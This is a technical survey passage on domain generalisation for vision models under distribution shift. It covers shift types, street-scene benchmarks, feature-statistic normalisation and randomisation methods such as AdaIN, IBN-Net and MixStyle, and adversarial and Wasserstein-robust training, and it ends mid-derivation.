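# Domain generalisation and robustness of vision models under distribution shift

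## Domains, distribution shift and what domain generalisation asks for

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on images from some sources so that it also works on images from sources absent from its training. Ordinary training relies on the assumption that the images a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training images. A different camera, season, city or hospital is enough to break that assumption, and accuracy can then fall substantially.

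Driving in bad conditions is a well-measured case of distribution shift. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, covers 50 cities, mostly by day and in good weather. Its annotators labelled each pixel with one of 19 classes, such as road, car, person or sky. Predicting a class for every pixel is called semantic segmentation. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) tested a Cityscapes-trained version of HRNet, then one of the strongest segmentation networks, on new street images recorded in Switzerland in bad conditions. HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, but 44.8 in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night.

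These scores are percentages of mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a class $c$, let $P_c$ be the pixels that the network assigns to the class and $T_c$ the pixels that truly belong to it. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap T_c|}{|P_c \cup T_c|},$$

and mIoU is the average over classes. The measure is strict: if a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels of which 50 are right, the union is 150 and the score is 33%. Every class also counts equally, so errors on motorcycles weigh as much as errors on road, though road fills far more of the picture.

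Fog left much of the useful information in the images. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on labelled images of the bad conditions, it scored 74.7 in fog and 65.3 at night. A single network trained on both those images and Cityscapes scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on the bad-condition images. Training only on clear days had not required the network to learn the cues that survive fog. Some of the 42-point drop may have other causes, since the camera and the country changed along with the weather.

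Much stronger networks have since reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, built a segmentation model on DINOv3, a large vision network pre-trained on web-scale image data, and also trained it on unlabelled bad-weather images. The model still confused sky with road in fog and snow.

### What a domain is, and how two domains differ

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, define a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$: a rule for how often each image turns up together with each label. In plainer terms it is a source of images with its own habits, such as one city, one camera or one hospital. A source domain supplies training data. A target domain is where the model then has to work. Distribution shift means that the two joint distributions differ, and a joint distribution splits into factors in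 two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

The names for the kinds of shift follow from which factor moves.

In covariate shift the inputs change, so $P(X)$ moves, while the right label for any given image stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) has the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, where brightness and contrast differ. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the frequencies of the labels, with each class looking as it did before. A disease may be commoner at one hospital than at another and present identically at both, as *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates it. (Zhou and colleagues use "label shift" for something else, a change in the set of classes itself.)

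Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between image and label. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of video from head-mounted cameras, traces much of it to ambiguous class boundaries. For example, two teams of annotators might disagree on whether a cobbled strip beside the carriageway is road or sidewalk. A model trained on one team's labels would then be wrong under the other's, even if it recognises the strip reliably. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), methods can often partly compensate for changes in inputs or label frequencies, because some component of the process that produced the data stays stable. When $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, neither ordinary transfer learning nor conventional adaptation offers any guarantees.

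Most work on domain generalisation therefore assumes that only $P(X)$ changes, which is convenient but only roughly true. Fog changes how everything looks, which is covariate shift, but it may also reduce the number of cyclists on the road, which changes the label frequencies. A flat pale patch that is nearly always sky on a clear day may be the front of a building in fog, so for small patches even $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. The ACDC annotators faced this problem when labelling regions that nobody could make out, and consulted a photograph of the same place in clear weather.

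The classical statistical remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target, but it can fail even when the shift is purely covariate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the inputs of the two domains may not overlap at all. For example, if no daytime photograph resembles a night-time one, reweighting the daytime photographs will not help.

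### What training may see of the target

Several related problems share this vocabulary but differ in their access to the target domain. Suppose a company has a segmentation model trained on clear-weather streets and wants to use it in a foggy city.

With transfer learning, the company labels images from the foggy city and fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on them. The new task may have a different set of classes. Labelling is slow, and a single ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate on average. Domain adaptation needs few or no labels from the foggy city. The company films while driving through the fog, then trains the model on these images together with the labelled clear ones. Test-time training adjusts the model while it is in use, updating its weights on each image or small batch of images as it arrives. Zhou and colleagues note that this needs computing power on the device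 and may be too slow for real-time work.

In domain generalisation, the model trains only on source domains, and its weights are fixed before the first target image arrives. Formally, given $N$ source domains with distributions $P^{(1)},\dots,P^{(N)}$, the aim is to train a model that has small error on a target distribution $P^{T}$ that differs from all of them, without using any samples from $P^{T}$.

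Researchers accept this hard condition because nobody can photograph every city in every weather beforehand, and a clinic cannot collect data from future patients. According to Zhou and colleagues, the problem began in medicine, where Blanchard and colleagues posed it in 2011 for the automatic sorting of blood cells. A classifier built on past patients did badly on new ones. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros had drawn attention to the same weakness by testing models across datasets. One person classifier was 99.6% accurate on its original dataset but only 11.8% accurate on another.

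The number of source domains affects which methods can be used. In the multi-source setting ($N>1$), a method can compare domains. A pattern that indicates a tumour in slides from three hospitals is more likely to work in a fourth than one that works in a single laboratory. Most research up to 2021 used this setting, and many of its methods require a domain label for each image. The single-source setting ($N=1$) does not allow such comparisons, so the natural approach is to create variety that the data lack, for example by changing feature statistics during training. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) defines the task as one labelled source and many unseen targets with the same classes, and tackles it by generating images in varied styles.

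Domains described as "unseen" are not always absent from training. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, object that many methods claiming to generalise from synthetic to real streets use real photographs in training, usually to copy their style. This is sensible engineering, but it makes comparison with stricter methods unfair. Large pre-trained networks add a further complication, because image collections from the web are bound to include conditions such as fog. For current models, "unseen" therefore mostly means absent from the training for the task at hand.

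### Feature maps and ordinary training

A colour image is represented as an array of $3 \times H \times W$ numbers, with one grid of height $H$ and width $W$ for each of the red, green and blue channels. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the array. Each filter produces a grid with large values wherever its pattern occurs. These grids, also called channels, are stacked to form a feature map. The first layer of ResNet-50, a network common in this literature, turns the three colour channels into 64, and its last block outputs 2,048. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, while those in late layers tend to respond to parts of objects. A channel's feature statistics are the mean and standard deviation of its values.

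Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. ERM looks for the weights with the smallest average loss on the training data. With source datasets $S_1,\dots,S_N$, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, write the average as

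$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_n} L(\theta,x,y),$$

so that each domain counts equally, whatever its size. With one source this is the plain average over images.

The ERM formula does not include the target domain. If a smooth bright texture identifies the sky in every training image, a model trained with ERM can rely on that texture, and the training loss will not reflect the cue's failure in fog. Researchers still use ERM as the baseline for every domain generalisation method.

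### Searching for a harmful change

Some methods search during training for inputs that raise the model's loss. Their main tool is projected gradient ascent. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight or input value. Ordinary training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss. Gradient ascent instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, while a projection keeps the changed input inside an allowed set.

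Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard way of finding harmful changes to pixels. Starting at or near an image $x$, their search repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and $\alpha$ the size of a step. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which each pixel value should move, and $\Pi$ returns any result outside the allowed set to the nearest point within it. Suppose that a pixel has the value 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, that it may move by at most 2, and that each step is 1. Three upward steps would take it to 123, and the projection puts it back to 122. (Mądry and colleagues call the procedure projected gradient descent, or PGD, because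 ascent on the loss is descent on its negative.)

Such a search may not find the worst allowed change, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that another search of the same type would not find a much worse change, though an isolated higher peak could still exist.

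Pixel-level adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The inner maximisation finds, for each image from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the change $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In practice, training alternates between these two steps on each batch.

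The bound $\epsilon$ is the most that any single pixel value may change, and it is set to keep the altered image looking the same to a person. Alhamoud and colleagues mainly use 2/255, which is two steps on the 256-level scale. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses 8/255 for small colour photographs and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for handwritten digits, so the bound is chosen for each dataset. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no change within the bound can fool the network on that image. This guarantee does not cover larger changes. Fog, for example, can brighten dark pixels by dozens of levels across a whole scene, far more than a bound of 2/255 allows.

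The template also applies when $\mathcal{S}$ contains changes to feature statistics instead of pixels, or when the worst case is taken over whole distributions near the training data.

A natural shift, such as fog, occurs independently of the model's weights and without anyone intending to make the model fail. An adversarial shift is a change that someone searches for because it makes the model fail, however unlikely it is to occur naturally. Methods that train against adversarially chosen styles use the same kind of search, but most of them do so to prepare for natural shifts.

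### The recurring benchmarks

The usual test protocol is leave-one-domain-out: train on all the domains of a dataset but one, test on the one held back, and repeat for each. Researchers mostly report the average over held-out domains, sometimes the worst. They also have to decide which version of a trained model to test, and choosing it by its score on target images breaks the rules of the problem, since the target has then influenced the result. These datasets come up most often:

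- **PACS** has 9,991 images of objects in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- **ImageNet variants** test classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large labelled collection of photographs. ImageNet-C holds photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 images in changed styles such as paintings, ImageNet-Sketch 50,000 sketches, and ImageNet-A 7,500 unedited photographs picked because classifiers get them wrong.
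- **GTAV to Cityscapes** trains on frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, for which pixel labels are cheap, and tests on real streets, usually also those of two other collections, BDD100K and Mapillary.
- **ACDC** has 4,006 street images split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

Some studies test on Foggy Cityscapes instead of real fog. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes it as the original Cityscapes photographs with fog added by a physical model, according to the distance of each point from the camera. The streets, camera and labels stay the same, so any drop in score is due to the simulated fog alone. A test in real fog is closer to what a vehicle will encounter, but the score is harder to interpret because it also reflects other differences between two places. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports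 that RefineNet, an older segmentation network that had seen none of the test collection's images in training, scored 34.6 mIoU on real fog in Zurich.

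## How channel means and variances describe the look of an image

The methods that prepare a network for new domains by changing its feature statistics grew out of style transfer, the task of repainting one picture in the style of another. For example, a program might make a photograph of a street look like a Monet while keeping the houses and trees in place. Gatys and colleagues showed that a network trained to recognise objects can be used for this task. They gradually adjusted the output's pixels until its feature statistics resembled those of the painting, which took about 14 seconds for a picture 256 pixels wide. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, cut this to about 0.03 seconds. They replaced the statistics of the photograph's feature map with the painting's in one calculation, and trained a second network to turn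 the changed map back into a picture.

### Exchanging the mean and deviation of each channel

Their calculation, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), treats each channel separately. Let $x$ be the feature map of the photograph and $y$ that of the painting. Channel $c$ of the photograph's map has $H \times W$ values, with mean and standard deviation

$$\mu_c(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}x_{c,h,w},\qquad \sigma_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big(x_{c,h,w}-\mu_c(x)\big)^2}.$$

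AdaIN then computes, for every channel,

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

The fraction removes the photograph's statistics and leaves a channel with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying by $\sigma(y)$ and adding $\mu(y)$ gives the channel the painting's statistics.

For example, a channel with only four values, 2, 4, 6 and 8, has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so its normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the same channel has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.12 in the painting, rescaling the normalised values to match gives 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Every value is lower and the gaps between neighbouring values have halved, but the strongest response is still at the same position.

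AdaIN mostly preserves a photograph's content because it changes each channel's mean and variance but not its spatial pattern. Huang and Belongie imagine a channel that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes gives the channel a high mean. AdaIN raises the photograph's channel to the same mean, so the decoder, the network that turns the channels back into an image, draws such strokes across the picture while the outlines in the photograph stay where they were. The decoder was trained on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, and it also worked on paintings it had not seen in training. Because it was trained to match the painting's means and standard deviations, its good scores on that measure are weak evidence that the method works, and the images it produces are better evidence.

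Huang and Belongie also ran a test of what normalisation removes. Networks commonly contain layers that compute

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned for each channel. In batch normalisation, the usual kind, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from all the images of a training batch together, and fixed averages replace them once training is over. In instance normalisation they come from each image on its own, in training and in use alike. Ulyanov and colleagues had found that style transfer networks do much better with instance normalisation, and thought the reason was that it evens out contrast. Huang and Belongie brought all their training images to the same contrast beforehand, and instance normalisation kept its lead. When they brought the images to the same style instead, the lead shrank to a fraction. Instance normalisation therefore seems to remove style in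 a broader sense than contrast.

Means and standard deviations are the simplest description of style. Gatys and colleagues earlier matched the Gram matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places. Huang and Belongie got similar pictures with either description, but expected richer statistics could improve quality further.

### Evidence that datasets differ in these statistics

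Paintings differ in style by design, but for domain generalisation it matters whether ordinary image datasets also differ in their channel means and variances, and whether those differences harm recognition.

Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced AdvStyle in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*. They described each street image by six numbers, the mean and standard deviation of its red, green and blue channels. On a plot of these numbers, GTAV frames were separate from real photographs, and far from those in Cityscapes. A separate comparison of pixel-value histograms also showed a gap. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. GTAV was 0.59 from Cityscapes, 0.34 from BDD100K and 0.32 from Mapillary.

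Zhong and colleagues then changed only the six numbers of GTAV test images, either by adding random noise or by substituting the numbers of images from the real datasets. Segmentation scores fell substantially every time and were lowest with the statistics of Cityscapes. This is better evidence than the plot because the streets, objects and labels stayed the same, so the change in statistics must have caused the drop. Statistics may not explain the whole drop from game to real streets, however, because real streets also have different layouts, different vehicles and finer textures.

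Inside the network, the differences in appearance are concentrated in the early layers. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Two at Once*, measured this in a ResNet-50. For each channel they took the mean response to each image and fitted a Gaussian to these means in domain $A$ and another in domain $B$. They then added the KL divergence from $A$ to $B$ and the one from $B$ to $A$. If the centres of the two Gaussians lie a distance $d$ apart and their standard deviations are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the sum simplifies to

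$$D=\frac12\left(\frac{s_A^2+d^2}{s_B^2}+\frac{s_B^2+d^2}{s_A^2}\right)-1,$$

which the authors averaged over the channels of a layer. If a channel's mean response centres on 5 in one domain and 3 in the other, with a spread of 1 in both, $D$ is 4. With a spread of 2 it is only 1, since the two sets of images then overlap more.

Pan and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with the same photographs repainted in the style of Monet, which differ only in appearance. The divergence between the two sets' channel means was high in the early layers and fell with depth. They also compared two halves of ImageNet with 500 different classes each, which differ in content. This divergence was mostly in the deep layers, with some in the early ones, and was so much smaller that they magnified it tenfold to make it visible on the same chart. Channel means in early layers are therefore a fairly good marker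 of appearance, but they also carry some content.

Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *Normalization Perturbation*, found the same pattern for weather. They compared Cityscapes with its simulated-fog version, Foggy Cityscapes. The channel statistics of the two sets formed separate groups, and the gap was again largest in the early layers. They also trained an object detector on Cityscapes. When its first two stages were frozen after ImageNet training, it scored a mean average precision of 58.1 out of 100 on clear images and 22.0 in fog. When those stages were also trained on Cityscapes, the clear score rose to 59.5, the fog score fell to 16.3, and the statistical gap between the two sets widened at every layer. Ordinary training had fitted the early layers more closely to the look of clear days, which made detection in fog worse.

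### Removing the statistics

If the channel statistics in a network's early layers describe the look of the source domain, one remedy is to normalise them away. Most recognition networks use batch normalisation, which does not do this because at test time it subtracts the same fixed average from every image. An unusually pale image therefore remains unusually pale in the next layer. Instance normalisation would remove the paleness, but also whatever the statistics contribute to recognition. When Pan and colleagues replaced every batch normalisation layer in ResNet-50 with instance normalisation, the network's error on ImageNet rose from 24.3% to 28.6%.

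Their solution, IBN-Net, uses instance normalisation (IN) sparingly and only in the earlier layers. It comes in two versions. IBN-Net-a splits the $C$ channels after the first convolution of a block into two halves:

$$\mathrm{IBN}(x)_c=\begin{cases}\mathrm{IN}(x)_c & c\le C/2,\\ \mathrm{BN}(x)_c & c> C/2,\end{cases}$$

where BN stands for batch normalisation. It does so in the first three of ResNet's four groups of blocks. Extending the change to the last group made the error worse, which fits the finding that deep statistics carry content. IBN-Net-b goes further. A ResNet block adds its output $F(x)$ to its input $x$, so appearance can bypass any normalisation inside the block. IBN-Net-b therefore normalises the sum, as $\mathrm{IN}(F(x)+x)$, after each of the first two groups, and also places an instance normalisation layer after the very first convolution.

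Pan and colleagues trained all three networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on altered ones. The figures are the percentage of images for which the network's first guess was wrong:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | IBN-Net-a | IBN-Net-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| All colour values raised by 50 | 28.2 | 25.5 | 23.8 |
| Contrast multiplied by 1.5 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 23.6 |
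| Repainted in the style of Monet | 54.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 |

IBN-Net-b lost no accuracy when the contrast changed, because multiplying the input by 1.5 multiplies the output of the first convolution by 1.5, and the normalisation directly after it divides that factor out. The Monet images raised the error of ResNet-50 by 30.2 points and that of IBN-Net-b by 26.8, so removing the statistics prevented only about a tenth of the increase. Early channel means and standard deviations describe brightness and contrast almost completely, but they evidently capture much less of a painter's style.

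The gain was larger on street scenes. When trained on GTAV and tested on Cityscapes, ResNet-50 scored 22.2 mIoU and IBN-Net-b scored 29.6. In the opposite direction, the score rose from 29.4 to 37.9. Domain adaptation methods of the time reported gains of 5.9 to 7.5 points from GTAV to Cityscapes, using target images. IBN-Net-a gained less across domains but did best on the source domain, scoring 69.1 on Cityscapes against 64.5 for ResNet-50. After training on GTAV, it also reached 65.5 when fine-tuned on 30% of the Cityscapes training data, while ResNet-50 reached 63.8 with all of it.

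Instance normalisation does not remove correlations between channels. Suppose one channel responds to blue and another to smooth surfaces. On clear days both respond to the sky, so they are strongly correlated, and normalising each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 leaves this correlation unchanged. Under a grey sky the correlation weakens, and a network that relies on it may fail. *RobustNet* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with instance selective whitening.

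Write the normalised feature map as a matrix $X_s$ with one row per channel. Then

$$\Sigma_s=\frac{1}{HW}X_sX_s^{\top}$$

holds the correlation of every pair of channels. Whitening pushes all these correlations to zero. But some of them encode content, and earlier work had found that full whitening can blur the boundaries of objects. Choi and colleagues therefore look for the correlations that depend on appearance. They train for five epochs, or passes through the data, and then feed the network each image twice, once as it is and once with its colours altered and some blur added. For each pair of channels they compute the variance between the two correlations and average it over all images. A correlation that goes from 0.8 to 0.2 has a variance of 0.09, and one that goes from 0.50 to 0.48 has 0.0001.

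A clustering algorithm sorts the pairs into three groups by this variance. The group with the lowest values counts as content and the method leaves it alone. The other two count as style. A mask $\tilde M$ is 1 for the style pairs and 0 elsewhere, and training continues with an extra loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ISW}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Sigma_s\odot\tilde M\|_1\big],$$

the average size of the masked correlations, which the network learns to keep small. The calculation takes place only in training, so the finished network runs as fast as before.

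Choi and colleagues trained models on GTAV and tested them on Cityscapes. The baseline scored 29.0, their own version of IBN-Net 33.9, whitening every correlation 33.2, and selective whitening 36.6. The selection clearly matters, since whitening everything did no better than IBN-Net. Selective whitening slightly lowered the score on GTAV itself, from 73.5 to 72.1. The baseline scored 77.5 on Cityscapes when trained there directly, so selective whitening was a real improvement for its time but closed only about a sixth of the gap between training on the game and training on real streets.

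The method also depends on its test for style, which alters only the colour and blurriness of images. Choi and colleagues therefore assume that domain shift consists of these changes. If snow disturbs a correlation that neither change affects, the method will class that correlation as content and keep it. Choi and colleagues suggest trying other kinds of alteration.

### Varying the statistics at random

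The alternative to removing the statistics is to make them unreliable. During training, these methods give a feature map new statistics $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$,

$$x'=\sigma'\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu',$$

and keep the label. Since the same road now turns up with many different statistics, the network gains less from relying on any of them. The change is switched off once training is over. The methods differ in where $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ come from.

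In permuted AdaIN (pAdaIN), by Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, they come from another image of the same batch. A random permutation $\pi$ assigns to each image $i$ a partner $\pi(i)$, and

$$\mu'_i=\mu(x_{\pi(i)}),\qquad \sigma'_i=\sigma(x_{\pi(i)}).$$

The swap of statistics is applied to a batch with probability $p$, and otherwise the batch stays as it is. It is meant to make classifiers depend less on global statistics and more on cues such as shape and texture, and the reported accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification also improves. If the channel from the example above, with mean 5 and deviation 2.24, is paired with one that has mean 3 and deviation 1.12, it takes on those values. It can receive a mean of 4 only if some image in the batch has one, but every set of statistics used in training belongs to a real image.

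MixStyle, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, interpolates between the two images. With a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mu'=\lambda\,\mu(x_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(x_j),\qquad \sigma'=\lambda\,\sigma(x_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(x_j).$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ the example channel gets mean 4 and standard deviation 1.68, and its values become 1.75, 3.25, 4.75 and 6.25. Swapping is the special case $\lambda=0$. The method has no parameters to learn and goes into the early layers of a network. An extended version, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), also mixes in the statistics of unlabelled images, using the network's own predictions as their labels.

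Interpolating between two styles produces only styles that lie between them. A mixture of a photograph and a sketch may resemble a third domain, which is why MixStyle originally mixed across several source domains. If the only source domain is images of clear days, every mixture will also look like a clear day. In *Feature-based Style Randomization for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2021) argue that even several source domains provide too few styles to mix. They instead train a small network that combines an image's own statistics with random noise to produce new ones.

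Domain Shifts with Uncertainty (DSU), from *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), draws the new statistics from Gaussians centred on the old ones:

$$\mu'=\mu(x)+\epsilon_\mu\,\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \sigma'=\sigma(x)+\epsilon_\sigma\,\Sigma_\sigma,\qquad \epsilon_\mu,\epsilon_\sigma\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The width $\Sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the channel's mean across the $B$ images of the batch,

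$$\Sigma_\mu^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\mu(x_b)-\bar\mu\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of those means, and $\Sigma_\sigma$ is the same quantity for the deviations. (Here $\Sigma$ denotes a width for each channel, and no longer a matrix of correlations.) For a batch of just the two example images, the means 5 and 3 give a width of 1, and the deviations 2.24 and 1.12 give a width of 0.56. A draw of $\epsilon_\mu=2$ would move the first image's mean from 5 to 7, beyond anything in the batch.

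Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023), who instead choose the widths adversarially in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, describe all three methods as confined to the space that the batch spans. This is a little too strong for DSU, because a Gaussian has no edge and about 2% of draws fall two or more widths above its centre. But the batch still sets the width. If all the training images come from daytime streets, a channel that responds to overall brightness will have nearly the same mean in each of them. Its width will then be small, and the statistics of a night-time image may lie ten or twenty widths away, where a draw practically never lands. DSU therefore adds the most variety to statistics that already vary in the source, while the target may differ from the source in others.

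All three methods shift each channel or multiply it by a positive number, which leaves the correlations between channels unchanged at the layer where they act. They therefore do not directly change the relations between channels that selective whitening suppresses. They also apply the same change at every position in a channel, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones.

The amount of variation also needs care. *PatchDSU* (2025), which applies DSU to spoken keyword recognition, notes that such augmentation can affect performance on the source domain, and treats its strength as a setting to tune.

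Zhong and colleagues compared several kinds of random variation under equal conditions, applying each to the six colour statistics of the input image. Their baseline, trained on GTAV, averaged 27.4 mIoU over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. Adding Gaussian noise to the statistics raised this to 33.1, while swapping them and interpolating them each gave 34.6. Varying the statistics at all made much more difference than where the new values came from. Selective whitening averaged 37.4 from the same baseline, which suggests that correlations between channels matter too. However, the random methods might have done better inside the network, where their inventors mostly use them.

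Randomly changing channel statistics during training can help even with a shift that the changes cannot imitate. When Fan and colleagues trained their detector with MixStyle on Cityscapes alone, which has no foggy images, its score on Foggy Cityscapes rose from 22.0 to 30.1, and its score on clear images hardly changed. Mixing the statistics of clear images seems to weaken the network's reliance on the statistics that fog disturbs.

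## Training against the worst nearby distribution

When a method draws new feature statistics at random, it is a matter of chance whether training ever includes the changes that cause errors. The alternative is to search for the most harmful change and train on it. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, did this for whole distributions of images, starting from a single source domain with distribution $P_0$. Their objective is

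$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The supremum (sup) is the largest average loss over the uncertainty set, or the limit that the losses approach if none reaches it. The set contains every distribution $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the source. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise this worst-case loss. With $\rho=0$ this is ordinary ERM. Whether a larger $\rho$ prepares a network for fog depends on the distance $D$, which should place foggy versions of the source images closer to the source than images that no longer show a street.

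### Measuring distance in learned features

Volpi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another. Suppose a network describes each image by one number, the source has two images, at 1 and 3, and $P$ has two, at 2 and 4. If moving an image costs half the squared distance, the optimal plan moves 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, at an average cost of 0.5. Moving 1 to 4 and 3 to 2 would cost 2.5. The KL divergence would be useless here because it is infinite whenever $P$ contains images that never occur in the source, and nearly all images from a new domain never occur there.

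The cost of turning image $x$ with label $y$ into image $x'$ with label $y'$ is

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

where $g(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, the list of features from which the final layer computes the class scores. The infinite term forbids any plan that turns an image with one label into an image with another. Without it, the easiest way to raise the loss on a 3 would be to relabel it as an 8.

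The distance is measured between features because pixel differences are a poor guide to content. Colouring a grey digit changes most of its pixels considerably but leaves the digit the same, so a network that recognises digits well should give both versions similar features. Sinha and colleagues had earlier measured the distance in pixels because they wanted to defend against imperceptible attacks. When Volpi and colleagues trained digit classifiers with each kind of distance, those trained with feature distance did better on unseen domains.

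With learned features, $\rho$ has no fixed meaning. Dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying the final layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the Wasserstein distance by 100. The features also change during training. A network that performs badly on foggy images may give them very different features from clear ones, which places them outside the set even though training on them would be most useful.

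### From distributions to single images

Nobody can search through all distributions directly, so Volpi and colleagues replace the fixed limit $\rho$ with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_P\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]-\gamma\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\Big\}.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of distance. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the worst distribution closer to the source and so corresponds to a smaller $\rho$.

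The penalty makes the problem much easier. Under a fixed limit, all images share one budget, and moving one of them further leaves less for the others. Under a fixed price there is no shared budget, so the search can treat each image separately. The supremum over distributions then equals the average, over the source images, of a surrogate loss

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)=\sup_x\Big\{L(\theta,x,y_0)-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\Big\}.$$

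This is the highest loss that any changed version $x$ of the image $x_0$ can reach, after subtracting the price of the change. To lower it, training finds the worst version and takes an ordinary gradient step on that image. (Strictly, the distance also depends on the weights, and the update ignores this. Volpi and colleagues call the procedure heuristic.)

Their algorithm repeats three steps for $K$ rounds:

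1. Train on the current dataset in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, 100 for digits and 500 for road scenes.
2. Draw images from the dataset and change the pixels of each image by gradient ascent on its loss minus the price, for 15 steps with digits and 50 with road scenes.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset under their original labels.

Training then continues on the enlarged dataset. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds have already changed, so several rounds can move images further from the originals than one round can.

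The infinite cost appears only in the theory, because the algorithm never checks whether a changed image still fits its label. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) use the same cost in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* and explicitly assume that the label still fits as long as the steps are small.

### How far the search moves an image

A short calculation gives the size of the change. Let $z_0=g(x_0)$ be the features of an image and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. If the features move by a small amount $d$, the loss rises by about $G\cdot d$ and the price is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|d\|^2$. The search therefore maximises

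$$G\cdot d-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|d\|^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d^\ast=\frac{G}{\gamma},\qquad \phi_\gamma\approx L+\frac{\|G\|^2}{2\gamma}.$$

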